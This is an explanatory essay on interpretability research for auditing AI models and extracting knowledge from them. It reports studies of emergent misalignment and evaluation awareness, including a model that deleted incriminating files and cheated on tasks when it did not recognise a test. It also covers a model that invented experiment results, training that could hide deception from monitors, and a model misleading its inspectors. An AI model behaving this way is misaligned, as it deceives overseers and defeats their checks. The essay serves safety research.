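Training a model for a narrow purpose can cause much broader misbehaviour. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) used a sparse autoencoder to compare a model before and after training that made it misaligned. Several features linked to misaligned characters had become more active. The most influential one responds to toxic characters in ordinary text. Steering towards it made a normal model give misaligned answers, and steering away from it made a misaligned model behave better.

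The researchers changed the feature and the behaviour changed as predicted, which is some of the best evidence that features can reveal a problem nobody deliberately planted. But the feature represents a kind of character and doesn't specify a goal.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report that accompanied that model in 2025, describes a similar comparison. On tests of misbehaviour, two features became notably less active over the later stages of training. One responds to mystical-sounding and often harmful AI characters, and the other to attempts to get around a model's safeguards by describing misaligned AIs. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model had become better aligned. But features for fake and fictional content became more active on the same kind of tests, so the model may have been less inclined to imitate a harmful AI partly because it treated the scenarios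 as artificial.

### Tests that the model recognises

A model shows *evaluation awareness* when it recognises that it is being tested, whether or not it states this in its output. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often stated that it was being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested the model for Anthropic, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

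Anthropic investigated this by training a sparse autoencoder on activations from the model's middle layer and looking for features that had become more active between an early version of the model and the final one. In scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, the features whose activity increased most included ones for fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and discussions of AI safety.

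This showed only that the model represented something related to tests. To find out whether these representations affected its behaviour, the researchers suppressed them by steering in the opposite direction at every position in the text. They tried ten features and four other vectors. One of the four was the difference between the activations for a sentence introducing a fictional scenario and an otherwise identical sentence introducing a real one.

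They ran the model on 100 scenarios in which it could, for example, delete evidence of its own misconduct. Without any suppression, it identified the situation as a test more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the vectors made it mention tests less often, and suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. Suppressing ten random features with the same strength produced no misbehaviour, so general disruption probably doesn't explain the result.

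In one scenario, the unaltered model refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test. It deleted them when one of the vectors was suppressed. This suggests that unspoken awareness of being tested contributed to the refusal, though Anthropic notes that the steering might simply have damaged the model's reasoning.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers chose the steering strength partly to maximise visible effects, and 8–9% is the highest result from 14 vectors. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent, which is only one or a few cases, and in tests involving financial crimes it stayed at zero. Without steering, an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the original scenarios and more than 40% of the sabotage ones.

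The researchers also checked whether the features predicted misbehavior when nobody was steering the model. They collected 1,000 responses from an early version and excluded those that mentioned a test. In the rest, the features predicted misbehavior only slightly better than chance.

Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness. The model needn't be planning to deceive the testers, since recognising a test might prompt the model to apply its ethical principles. In longer, more varied tests, suppressing the vectors mostly made the model more likely to follow harmful instructions, and it didn't pursue harmful goals of its own. The experiment therefore found a weakness in the tests but no sign of a hidden goal.

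### What newer system cards report

Evaluation awareness has remained common in later models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested. Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5, released the same month, had significant awareness of being tested and graded, and that this awareness was "not always verbalized".

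Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, uses NLAs to find such cases. An AI investigator reviewed transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model. It looked for differences between what the model wrote and what the NLA's descriptions of its activations suggested.

One transcript was a long simulated conversation with a user who had become emotionally dependent on the model. The model responded well, encouraging the user to see a therapist. Nobody had mentioned grading, but the NLA described the conversation as "a reward-model scoring example". In another transcript, the model wrote that one of two game strategies had won in its test runs, although it had no way to run code. The NLA described the passage as an invented account of an experiment.

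The claim in the second example is false, which is easy to verify without the NLA. The NLA adds evidence that the model represented the claim as false while making it, which would distinguish a lie from a mistake, but there is no independent way to check this. The description of grading has the same problem, since the NLA could have produced a plausible interpretation of an artificial-looking conversation. Anthropic does not consider any of the investigator's findings to be a sign of significant misalignment.

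In November, Anthropic measured Claude Mythos 5.2's unspoken awareness of being tested. An AI judge rated each test transcript from 1 to 10, where a score of 6 or more meant that evidence from the model's internals linked this awareness to a concrete choice. According to a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

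The post reasonably criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. In some of the Mythos 5.1 transcripts, the internal evidence suggested that the model recognised a test and behaved well, and in others that it recognised a test and misbehaved anyway. The 43% may also be unreliable as a measure of influence, because it depends on finding a causal link in the tools' reports, and Karvonen and colleagues found that such reports almost never include one.

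A simple behavioural experiment can give a more direct answer. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line saying it was part of a benchmark. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 (the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2) cheated in 7% of attempts, down from 34%. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The experiment also measures the effect of telling a model that it is being tested, which may differ from the effect of the model working this out itself.

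### Training on the signal

A language model can respond differently to a test when it recognises that it is being tested, whereas a protein doesn't change its behaviour because a biologist is measuring it. Looking inside the model may let researchers detect this recognition when the model's output doesn't mention it, or suppress it. But using what they find to train the model creates a new problem.

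*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* quotes a general statement of the problem: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." For example, suppose an internal signal usually appears when a model deceives someone, and developers penalise the model whenever the signal appears. Training could reduce the penalty by making the model more honest, or by changing how the model represents deception so that the signal no longer appears when the model deceives. The developers would see the same improvement in both cases.

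The model doesn't need to intend any of this, because training favours whatever lowers the penalty. A milder version of the problem arises if developers train many models and release the one with the weakest signal, since they may be choosing a model in which the signal fails. Developers can reduce the risk by using some signals only for checking, not for training or selection. Even then, a check gradually loses its value if they keep changing the training until the model passes.

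### Whether interpretability can find deception reliably

A common argument for interpretability is that a deceptive AI could imitate good behaviour perfectly, but its internal computations would be much harder to fake. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, used to believe this made interpretability a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, or even the only one. Nanda now thinks people who make this argument apply a double standard, because they take the flaws of behavioural tests seriously but overlook equally serious flaws in interpretability.

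Nanda's main reason is that proving something is absent is very hard. Sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly and sometimes miss features. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy, half-learned rules alongside cleaner structures. Nanda guesses that deception would be in the cleaner part but isn't sure. If researchers understood 99% of a model and found no deception, they would still have to worry about the remaining 1%. They also have no right answer to measure progress against, and a capable enough model might learn to make its computations hard to read.

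Nanda suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and doubts that behavioural tests could meet that standard either. The argument is mainly about systems far more intelligent than people. Nanda still supports interpretability research as one of several layers of defence, because an imperfect check is useful if it catches some of what the others miss.

The evidence so far partly supports this more modest view. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment showed that the model's behaviour depended on its awareness of being evaluated, which ordinary testing could only suggest. *AuditBench* is less encouraging, because in its main example of a sparse autoencoder helping, behavioural tools helped more. If internal tools mostly find what good prompting would also find, adding them improves the overall defence much less than it appears to.

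One reply to Nanda is that a safeguard can be worth having even if it isn't close to perfect. Amodei's 2027 target was to reliably detect most model problems, a lower bar than 99.9% protection against catastrophe. Nanda acknowledges that Amodei's essay doesn't explicitly claim that interpretability is the only reliable path. The remaining disagreement is about how much confidence a clean result should give. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

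Another reply is that AI systems could do far more interpretability research than people can. Nanda takes this possibility seriously and declines to predict what large numbers of very capable AI systems might achieve, for example by inspecting every feature of a model in detail. Anthropic already uses AI investigators to read NLA descriptions. More investigators could examine more features, but they would still have no right answer to check their findings against. They would also have to be trustworthy.

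*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* is more sceptical than Nanda. It argues that if a company announced that it had found deception in a model, ordinary prompting would probably have contributed more to the discovery than interpretability. It also argues that listing all of a model's features and checking each one would not ensure safety, because deception can arise from how harmless parts interact. The *AuditBench* results fit the claim about prompting, at least for planted behaviours. The Sonnet 4.5 results count somewhat against that claim, because suppressing the features produced misbehaviour that the unaltered model had not shown in the same scenarios.

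Nanda is more optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment than to rule it out. If a model did something alarming, such as inserting security holes into important code, researchers might use interpretability tools to find possible explanations, then test them by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which researchers used NLAs to explain odd behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because of faulty training data. In all four, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

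## Which methods carry over from one purpose to the other

Researchers who look for biology in protein models use many of the same tools as researchers who audit language models, so progress on one purpose could help the other. A tool that works for biologists might also work for auditors, and a finding about one network might hold for another. A tool's success in biology, where answers are easier to check, might also give auditors more reason to trust it. The evidence differs for each of these three possibilities.

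### Discovering concepts and acting on them

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a mixed record. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is because SAEs do poorly when researchers already know which concept they care about, such as whether a text mentions dogs, and well when researchers want to find out which concepts matter, such as what popular headlines have in common.

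Their main example of discovery is an earlier study by the same five researchers. They took texts with a number attached, such as headlines and the engagement each received, and trained an SAE on a language model's numerical representations of those texts. They picked the features that best predicted engagement and had a language model describe each one, using the descriptions as hypotheses about what attracts readers. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than simpler methods, including asking a language model directly, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

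In the other example, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how a language model writes rhymes. The model ended one line with "grab it" and the next with "rabbit". A feature for rabbits was active before the model began the second line, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme. Further experiments in which they changed the activations supported this.

Peng and colleagues suggest a reason for the pattern. An SAE's coefficients can't contain more information than the activations it reads, so a probe trained on the original activations has an advantage whenever labelled examples exist. When researchers don't yet know which concept to look for, they have no labels to train a probe on, but an SAE at least gives them a list of candidates. Unreliable features also do less harm in discovery than in detection, where the feature's errors become the detector's errors. If a feature leads researchers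 to suspect that headlines about protests attract readers, they can check this on the headlines themselves.

### Results on known concepts

Kantamneni and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Gurgurov and colleagues each compared SAEs with simpler methods on concepts chosen in advance. Peng and colleagues summarise the first two studies. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 papers, covers the third.

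| Study | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni | 113 yes-or-no questions about text, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player (Gemma 2 9B) | SAE features added no predictive power to probes on the activations |
| Wu | Detecting 500 concepts in text (Gemma 2 2B) | Four simpler methods did better, including logistic regression and prompting |
| Wu | Making a model's answers include a given concept | Prompting and further training did better |
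| Gurgurov | Making a model answer in a chosen language (Llama 3.1 8B) | Steering scored 42.3 with an SAE and 84.5 without one |

Kantamneni and colleagues also tried scarce data, unbalanced classes and wrong labels, conditions that might have favored an SAE. The gap in the last row is large, but the two methods steered different layers of the network, so Lamsiyah and colleagues don't attribute the whole gap to the SAE.

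In the test closest to oversight, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Negative results for sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks*, 2025) tried to detect when a user wants help with something harmful. They expected SAEs to do well when the test prompts differed from the training prompts. A probe on the raw activations can pick up many accidental patterns in the training data, whereas a probe limited to a few SAE features should have to rely on the concepts that matter.

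They trained on 4,046 prompts, with harmful ones from the HarmBench collection and harmless ones from the Alpaca collection. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get a model to comply with a request it should refuse. The 3,850 test prompts came from other collections and used other jailbreaks. The test also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as ones that only asked the model to find synonyms for the words in a dangerous request.

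An ordinary linear probe on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. The best single SAE feature did worse. Probes that used five or more SAE features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but lost more accuracy on unfamiliar ones than the ordinary probe did. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Retraining the SAEs on chat conversations helped, but the ordinary probe still did better. Smith and colleagues add that Apollo Research also found that ordinary probes did better than SAE-based ones when it tried to detect deceptive behaviour.

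The project also had one success with SAEs. The researchers noticed that one of the features that best separated the two sets of training prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting them. The researchers removed this and similar differences before training the final probes. Using the SAE in this way probably made the ordinary probe look better than it otherwise would have.

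This fits Peng and colleagues' distinction, since in a single project SAEs were worse at detecting a known concept but useful for finding an unsuspected one. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar dataset flaws without using an SAE, by reading the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe. An SAE can therefore be useful for discovery without being the best tool for it.

After these results, DeepMind's team made SAE research a lower priority. Peng and colleagues remained optimistic, although the title of their paper's 2026 conference version no longer includes the advice against using SAEs on known concepts.

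### Marks's objections

Sam Marks, who led the study with the planted objective and four teams of auditors, objected to how DeepMind interpreted its results. Marks argued that even an SAE that perfectly separated a model's concepts might not give probes that generalise better, because that also requires classifiers to work better when they depend on only a few concepts. If they don't, the experiment provides little evidence about SAEs. DeepMind's researchers partly agreed, writing that they had become much less sure whether even an ideal SAE should give better probes.

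A commenter on the post raised a related problem. The labels for "harmful intent" came from people, but the model might use a slightly different concept. An SAE that recovered the model's concept exactly would then score worse than a probe trained on the human labels. A fairer test would compare how well each method predicts the model's behaviour, such as whether it is about to refuse a request.

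A chess researcher who hopes to learn from AlphaZero wants the model's own concepts, including those that differ from human ones. An auditor who wants to predict what a model will do also needs the model's own concepts. A company that only wants to block harmful requests instead needs a detector for harm as people understand it. DeepMind's test is a good guide for the company's task but a poorer one for the other two.

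Neel Nanda, a co-author of the DeepMind study, replied to Marks that this experiment was only part of why the team changed its mind. He said that several other attempts to use SAEs had failed, that SAEs had many known defects, and that their few successes were in contrived tasks or in discovery. Marks accepted much of this but thought some of it was evidence against interpretability in general. For example, in the game with the planted objective, searching the training data by meaning worked well and didn't require looking inside the model.

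Marks also described a problem that doesn't fit neatly on either side of the distinction. Suppose a model could be reporting what it believes or what it thinks the user believes. Researchers know both concepts, but they can't train a probe to tell the two mechanisms apart if the beliefs agree in all of their data. Features might help, because a person can read their descriptions and work out which mechanism is active.

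In an earlier test of this idea, Marks and others removed the influence of gender from a classifier of short biographies without using any labels for gender. A person picked out the SAE features that seemed to concern gender, and the researchers switched them off. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too, so the task had been easier than it looked. Marks estimates that problems nobody anticipated account for only about 35% of interpretability's value, and attributes most of the rest to cases like these. Another participant doubted that such cases would be common in practice if developers put as much effort into collecting better data as into interpretability.

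### Discovery in science and in safety

Peng and colleagues list auditing and safety among the uses of discovery, alongside social science and medicine. Sorting the uses of SAEs into good and poor therefore doesn't separate extraction from oversight.

| | Concept known in advance | Concept not known |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge extraction | Which of these proteins bind zinc? | What do proteins that fail in this experiment have in common? |
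| Oversight | Is this user asking for help with a crime? | What does this model do that its developers didn't intend? |

On this evidence, ordinary probes are a sensible first choice for the questions on the left, and SAEs are worth trying for those on the right. Even for those, generating many varied prompts worked better than SAEs in *AuditBench*. But that method has no obvious equivalent for a protein model, which can't describe in words what it has learned, so SAEs may have fewer good alternatives in biology than in language.

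Discovery also has to meet a higher standard in oversight, because an auditor needs to know what the search missed. Some of the misses are systematic. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, show that each SAE design can find only certain kinds of concept. In a standard SAE, a feature is active when

w·h + b > 0

Each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary in the space of activations. Suppose a network represents a concept by giving the activation vector *h* a length between 1 and 2. The concept then occupies a ring, or a shell in higher dimensions, and no flat boundary can separate it from the points both inside and outside it. Several features could each cover part of the ring, but none would represent the whole concept.

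Top-k SAEs have a different weakness. They use the same number of features for every input, although some concepts need one direction and others need many. Hindupur and colleagues confirmed both weaknesses on artificial data, and saw similar failures in a small network trained on formal languages and in an image model. Their design measures distances from learned points and can vary the number of active features. It did better on these tests, but they doubt that any single design is best for every network.

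An auditor who relies on a single dictionary design may therefore miss every concept of a certain shape, however many features the dictionary contains. Using several different designs would guard against this better than using several dictionaries of the same design.

### Scientific models as a testing ground

Goodfire recommends testing interpretability tools on scientific models partly because researchers can check the results against known facts about the physical world. For example, Goodfire could read a species' place on the tree of life from Evo 2's activations and compare it with the tree biologists already have. Many scientific models also outperform people at a narrow task, so their internals are probably complicated enough to be a demanding test.

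Both reasons are sound, but the ground truth is about the domain, and an auditor needs to know whether a tool describes the model correctly. Suppose an SAE finds no feature for zinc binding in a protein model. Biologists know that some proteins bind zinc, but an auditor can't conclude from that whether the model failed to learn this or the SAE failed to find it. A feature that matches nothing in biology could also accurately represent a mistake the model makes.

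Researchers can evaluate a tool better when they build what it has to recover. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers generated artificial activations from 128 known features and checked how many a top-k SAE could recover. The SAE recovered 98.4% when it kept 20 coefficients for each input, but only 23.4% when it kept 50. Researchers could not have measured this drop on Evo 2, because they have no list of its true features. They test auditing methods in the same way, using language models with planted behaviour.

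Testing a tool on scientific models also doesn't show whether it works against concealment, because nobody trains a protein model to hide information. In *AuditBench*, internal tools stopped helping once models had stronger training in concealment, which no one could have predicted from success on protein models.

Goodfire's essay names no method that researchers validated on a scientific model and then used to oversee another system. The protein and genome studies instead took methods from work on language models and applied them to biology. The closest case to what Goodfire has in mind may be the work that scored SAEs on how well they recovered the board position from chess and Othello networks, which aimed to improve SAEs for language models. But those networks were small and trained on games.

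### Scores that random networks can match

The *automated interpretability score*, a widely used measure of a feature, doesn't need a ground truth. A language model describes the feature and then uses the description to predict how active it will be on new inputs, as Claude did with ESM-2's features. The score measures how well the predictions match the feature's actual activity, and researchers often report the average over many features.

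This score can be high for a network that has learned nothing. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that when researchers trained SAEs on transformers with random parameters, the average scores were similar to those for trained transformers in several of the settings tested. Some features of trained networks clearly reflect learning, but we can't tell from the average which ones or how many.

One possible explanation is that text already has a sparse structure, since any passage contains only a few of all possible words and topics, and a random network may preserve that structure. Another is that the random network adds sparse structure itself. In the simplest case, an SAE could find a feature for the word "Tuesday" because the activations differ whenever that word is present. A language model would describe the feature correctly and get a high score, but the feature would reveal nothing about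 what a network learns from training.

The protein studies suggest a better test for auditors to use. When Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's parameters, features for single amino acids remained but matches with Swiss-Prot did not. The trained network therefore differed from the shuffled one in capturing facts that aren't visible in any single part of the input. Language has no equivalent of Swiss-Prot, but researchers could collect facts about texts that depend on more than the individual words, such as whether a later sentence contradicts an earlier one.

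Both groups need a random network as a control. A feature that the random network also has can't contain a discovery made during training. In an audit, such a feature may show that a text mentions deception, but it is no evidence that the model has learned to deceive.

### A patch that opens an unused route

A tool's failures carry over more easily than its successes, because a failure that follows from how the tool works can occur in any network, while a tool that succeeds on one network may not work on the next. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss one such failure, which Makelov and colleagues found in activation patching.

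Suppose two numbers in a network's activations matter. The first is 1 when a sentence is about Paris and −1 when it is about Rome, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read the second number, and would answer "Paris" if it were 1, but it is always 0 in normal running. The network gets its answer by some other route. A researcher now patches the direction

v = (1, 1)/√2

from a Paris sentence, with activations (1, 0), into a Rome sentence, with activations (−1, 0). The patch replaces the component along *v* and leaves the rest in place:

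(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, so the network outputs "Paris". The patch created a route that the network never uses by itself, which makes it seem that the network uses *v* to store the city.

This problem matters to an auditor who wants to know why the model behaves as it does, and to a scientist who wants to know what a model's predictions depend on. Someone who only wants to change the answer can ignore it. Patching a whole layer avoids this particular problem, because every number in the layer then comes from a state that the network really produced. The experiments that patched whole representations in folding models are therefore safer in this respect than experiments that edit a single direction.

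### Findings about one network

Extending a claim about one model to another needs evidence. AlphaZero's concept for sacrificing a queen is a direction among the 16,384 numbers in one of its layers. That direction has no meaning in a language model, which has different activations, learned from different data for a different task. Similarly, a feature for a nuclear localisation signal in ESM-2 is not evidence about whether a chatbot flatters its users.

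Findings sometimes carry over between networks that have a lot in common. The three folding models represented distances similarly enough that researchers could translate activations from one to another, but all three had learned to predict the same kind of structure from similar data.

The larger obstacle is that extraction concerns what a model has learned about its subject, while an auditor wants to know what the model does with that knowledge and why. A language model could represent all of chemistry correctly and still be willing to help a poisoner. Extracting its knowledge of chemistry would show researchers what it could help with, which is relevant to safety, but not whether it would agree to help.

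General facts about how networks store information are more likely to carry over, because they don't depend on the subject. If most networks spread their concepts over many neurons, biologists and auditors both need a tool like the sparse autoencoder (SAE) to separate the concepts. Researchers have recently disagreed about whether this is true.

### Whether neurons were legible all along

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had been wrong to think neurons are hopelessly tangled. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, was among the first researchers to report evidence for superposition, the theory that networks fit in extra concepts by spreading each one over many neurons.

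Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image network. One of its neurons responded to both cats and cars, which seemed unrelated. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that both share. Cammarata also re-examined a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons and be stored there for later use. No later layer reads that combination of neurons, and Cammarata knows of no other published example.

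The last layer of InceptionV1 was hard to interpret, which Cammarata attributes to the network's design. After retraining it on the same data with more modern components, Cammarata found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. This held for versions that differed 300-fold in size. Smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car, but these neurons did not combine unrelated things.

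Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. (A neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each counts as a pole.) About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project at OpenAI that Cammarata had started used weaker tools on an older model and found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

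Many of the apparent exceptions come from what Cammarata calls *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron's role broadens during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then expanded to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Whether this is one role or two is partly a matter of definition, and Cammarata says the percentages depend on such choices and on how many weak activations one counts.

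*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed with measurements on a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of its many groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those groups to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote descriptions of neurons, and another model used them to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage.

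The 95% is less impressive than it sounds because the comparison was with random text. Peng and colleagues point out that even a generic description can separate the texts that most activate a feature from random ones. A description such as "places in America" would probably do well for a neuron that responds only to Colorado. Tigges and colleagues also ran a harder test, using the descriptions to simulate a neuron's activity token by token. When the neuron was strongly active, the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing it. Given what random transformers can score, it would help to know how well the same procedure does on an untrained copy of the network.

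### What the critics dispute

*Media Monitor* reports that some researchers greeted the essay as a historic moment and others were unimpressed. Chris Potts of Stanford University, a co-author of the study with 500 concepts, called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture significantly. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

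Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% conflict less than they seem to, because a researcher can know what almost every neuron responds to and still have little idea how a billion-parameter network combines those neurons to write a proof or refuse a request.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models. For each model, the test found how many neurons it has to keep on each token for its error to rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, as one would hope. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token.

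Goodfire's figure for its own model also depends on which neurons one counts. Tigges and colleagues did not cut one group of neurons that is active on every token. If that group is counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of about 8%.

OpenAI has discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. So Goodfire has a commercial stake in the claim, but it has published some of the evidence, and outsiders have begun to test it. inneratom-ai plans to check the 90% figure next.

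### What legible neurons would change

If Cammarata is right, researchers could study a network's own neurons without first training a second network, the SAE, to approximate it. They would also avoid the SAE's errors, including its omission of concepts that its design can't represent.

This would make the early steps of knowledge extraction easier. It isn't yet clear that the claim holds for scientific models, because Cammarata's evidence comes from images and language. Simon and Zou found that few of ESM-2's neurons matched known biology, but they examined the 320 numbers that each layer passes to the next, while Cammarata and Tigges mean the units inside each layer's own calculation. Someone could repeat the comparison with those units. If the units turned out to be readable, a biologist would still have to show that what they respond to is real, new and useful.

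Legible neurons would help oversight more, because auditors need to examine the whole model, but oversight would also have more left to explain. If 2–4% of the neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model were not understood, as Cammarata estimates for Qwen3-32B, roughly 6,000 to 11,000 of the 286,000 needed for each token would be unexplained. The rare roles of familiar neurons may matter too. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare mode for tornadoes. Auditors have to look for other exceptions of this kind, even though a biologist could ignore them.

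testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, welcomes the results but recalls that one of the original reasons for this research was to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody has seen yet, including in unfamiliar situations. People write descriptions of neurons from texts they already have. Even a very accurate description may not cover what the neuron does in a situation that none of those texts resembles.

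## Extracting knowledge as an alternative to deploying AI agents

*Microscope AI* is a proposal to build advanced models solely to extract knowledge from them, whereas researchers usually extract knowledge from models that other people go on using. People would train a model to predict data, read out what it had learned and act on that knowledge themselves, without ever letting the model act. This would be an alternative to deploying AI *agents*, which pursue goals by taking actions such as running software or sending messages. Supporters hope to gain much of the benefit of advanced AI with less of the risk, because a hidden goal is most dangerous in a system that can act on it.

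The proposal comes from Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI when Evan Hubinger wrote *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019). The post is Hubinger's interpretation, but Olah called it pretty accurate and added that Cammarata had coined the name "microscope AI". Olah saw four ways in which interpretability could make AI safer and ranked microscope AI last. The others were checking models before release, designing them deliberately instead of by trial and error, and giving them feedback during training on how they reach their answers.

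Olah explains the idea with Google Translate. Someone who types in a sentence and reads the translation is using the program as an *oracle*, a system that people value for its answers. A microscope would be an interface that lets a linguist study all the knowledge of language the program has implicitly learned, without asking for a translation.

Hubinger later set out the proposal in two steps:

1. Train a predictive model on data that people want to understand, and use interpretability tools to verify that it isn't performing any *optimization*, which means searching for ways to achieve an objective.
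2. Use the tools to find out what the model learned about the data, and let people use this to make decisions.

Suppose a health ministry wants to slow the spread of drug-resistant bacteria. It could give an agent control over hospitals' drug orders. With microscope AI, it would instead train a model to predict resistance from bacterial genomes and prescription records. Researchers would extract the patterns the model had learned, and officials would decide which drugs to hold back.

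In an earlier essay that Hubinger quotes, Olah wrote that "understanding your model has to imply understanding the data it works on". Even if this is right, the ministry would only understand the data. Patterns in data can mislead people, as the asthma rule did, so the ministry would need to run experiments as well as study the model.

### Whether a predictor can be free of aims

Training rewards a predictor for matching its data, regardless of how its outputs affect the world. Olah therefore thinks predictors raise far fewer safety concerns than systems that learn from the results of their own actions. One participant in the discussion of Hubinger's post argued that a predictor, unlike a robot vacuum cleaner that has to model what its movements will do, need not model the consequences of its outputs, and that without such a model it can't plan to manipulate anyone.

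Hubinger doubts that there is a clear line between predicting and optimizing. A good enough model of the world should be able to answer questions such as "What is this player's best move?", which probably requires searching for good moves. The chess network that estimated players' Elo ratings is a mild example. To predict a master's next move, it has to compute something about which moves are good, even though its training never rewarded winning. Rejecting every model that shows signs of search would rule out many useful predictors, but a more lenient check would have to establish whose objective the search serves.

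Hubinger also cites an argument by the researcher Paul Christiano about an idealised predictor. This predictor considers every possible computer program, favours short ones, and trusts those that have matched the data so far. Some of these programs might simulate worlds with intelligent inhabitants, who could work out that someone was using their outputs as predictions. The inhabitants could then predict correctly until a wrong prediction would serve their own purposes. No computer could run this predictor, and Hubinger leaves open whether anything similar would happen in a real network.

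Microscope AI doesn't require a model trained to predict. AlphaZero was trained to win games, and researchers could still look for new concepts inside it. But the argument that predictors are safer doesn't cover systems trained this way. It applies much better to ESM-2, which only fills in hidden amino acids, so there is little reason for it to develop goals. However, ESM-2 was trained only on proteins, so it couldn't replace a general-purpose agent.

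### Checking the model first

Extraction still depends on oversight, because Hubinger's first step is to verify that the model isn't optimizing before people rely on the knowledge extracted from it. This requires ruling out optimization anywhere in the model, and auditors often miss even goals that were planted there.

Even a model that never acts may need this check, because it can still affect the world through the people who study it. If it had an aim and could anticipate that researchers would inspect it, it might represent information in a way that misled them into carrying out its plan. This is speculative and would take a far more capable model than ESM-2. Still, Olah's case for checking models before release also assumes that they aren't actively trying to deceive the tools used to check them.

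The need for the check depends on whether people can test the findings without the model. The theorem about knots would be true even if the network that inspired it had been malicious. A laboratory could test a proposed mechanism of drug resistance on living bacteria.

Tests of this kind expose false findings but not missing ones. Researchers who confirmed nine mechanisms would not learn that the model had represented a tenth in a form their tools couldn't read. People also can't test some advice before acting on it, such as how to respond to a military threat. To replace agents with microscopes in such decisions, people would first need very reliable oversight.

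### Reading out enough to be useful

Olah compares reading a network to decompiling a program, or turning machine instructions back into code that people can understand. The resulting code might be as long as the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines, but it would be faithful to the network. One of Olah's colleagues explained that a faithful version could replace the original without reducing its accuracy.

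The formula for dark matter halos falls short of this, even though it came from a small network built to be easy to read. Researchers can change a folding model's predictions in specific ways by editing its distance map. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, is therefore too sweeping when it argues that years of work on networks' internal mechanisms have failed to provide insight into how AI behaves. But a microscope that could replace agents would need far more than a few well-understood components.

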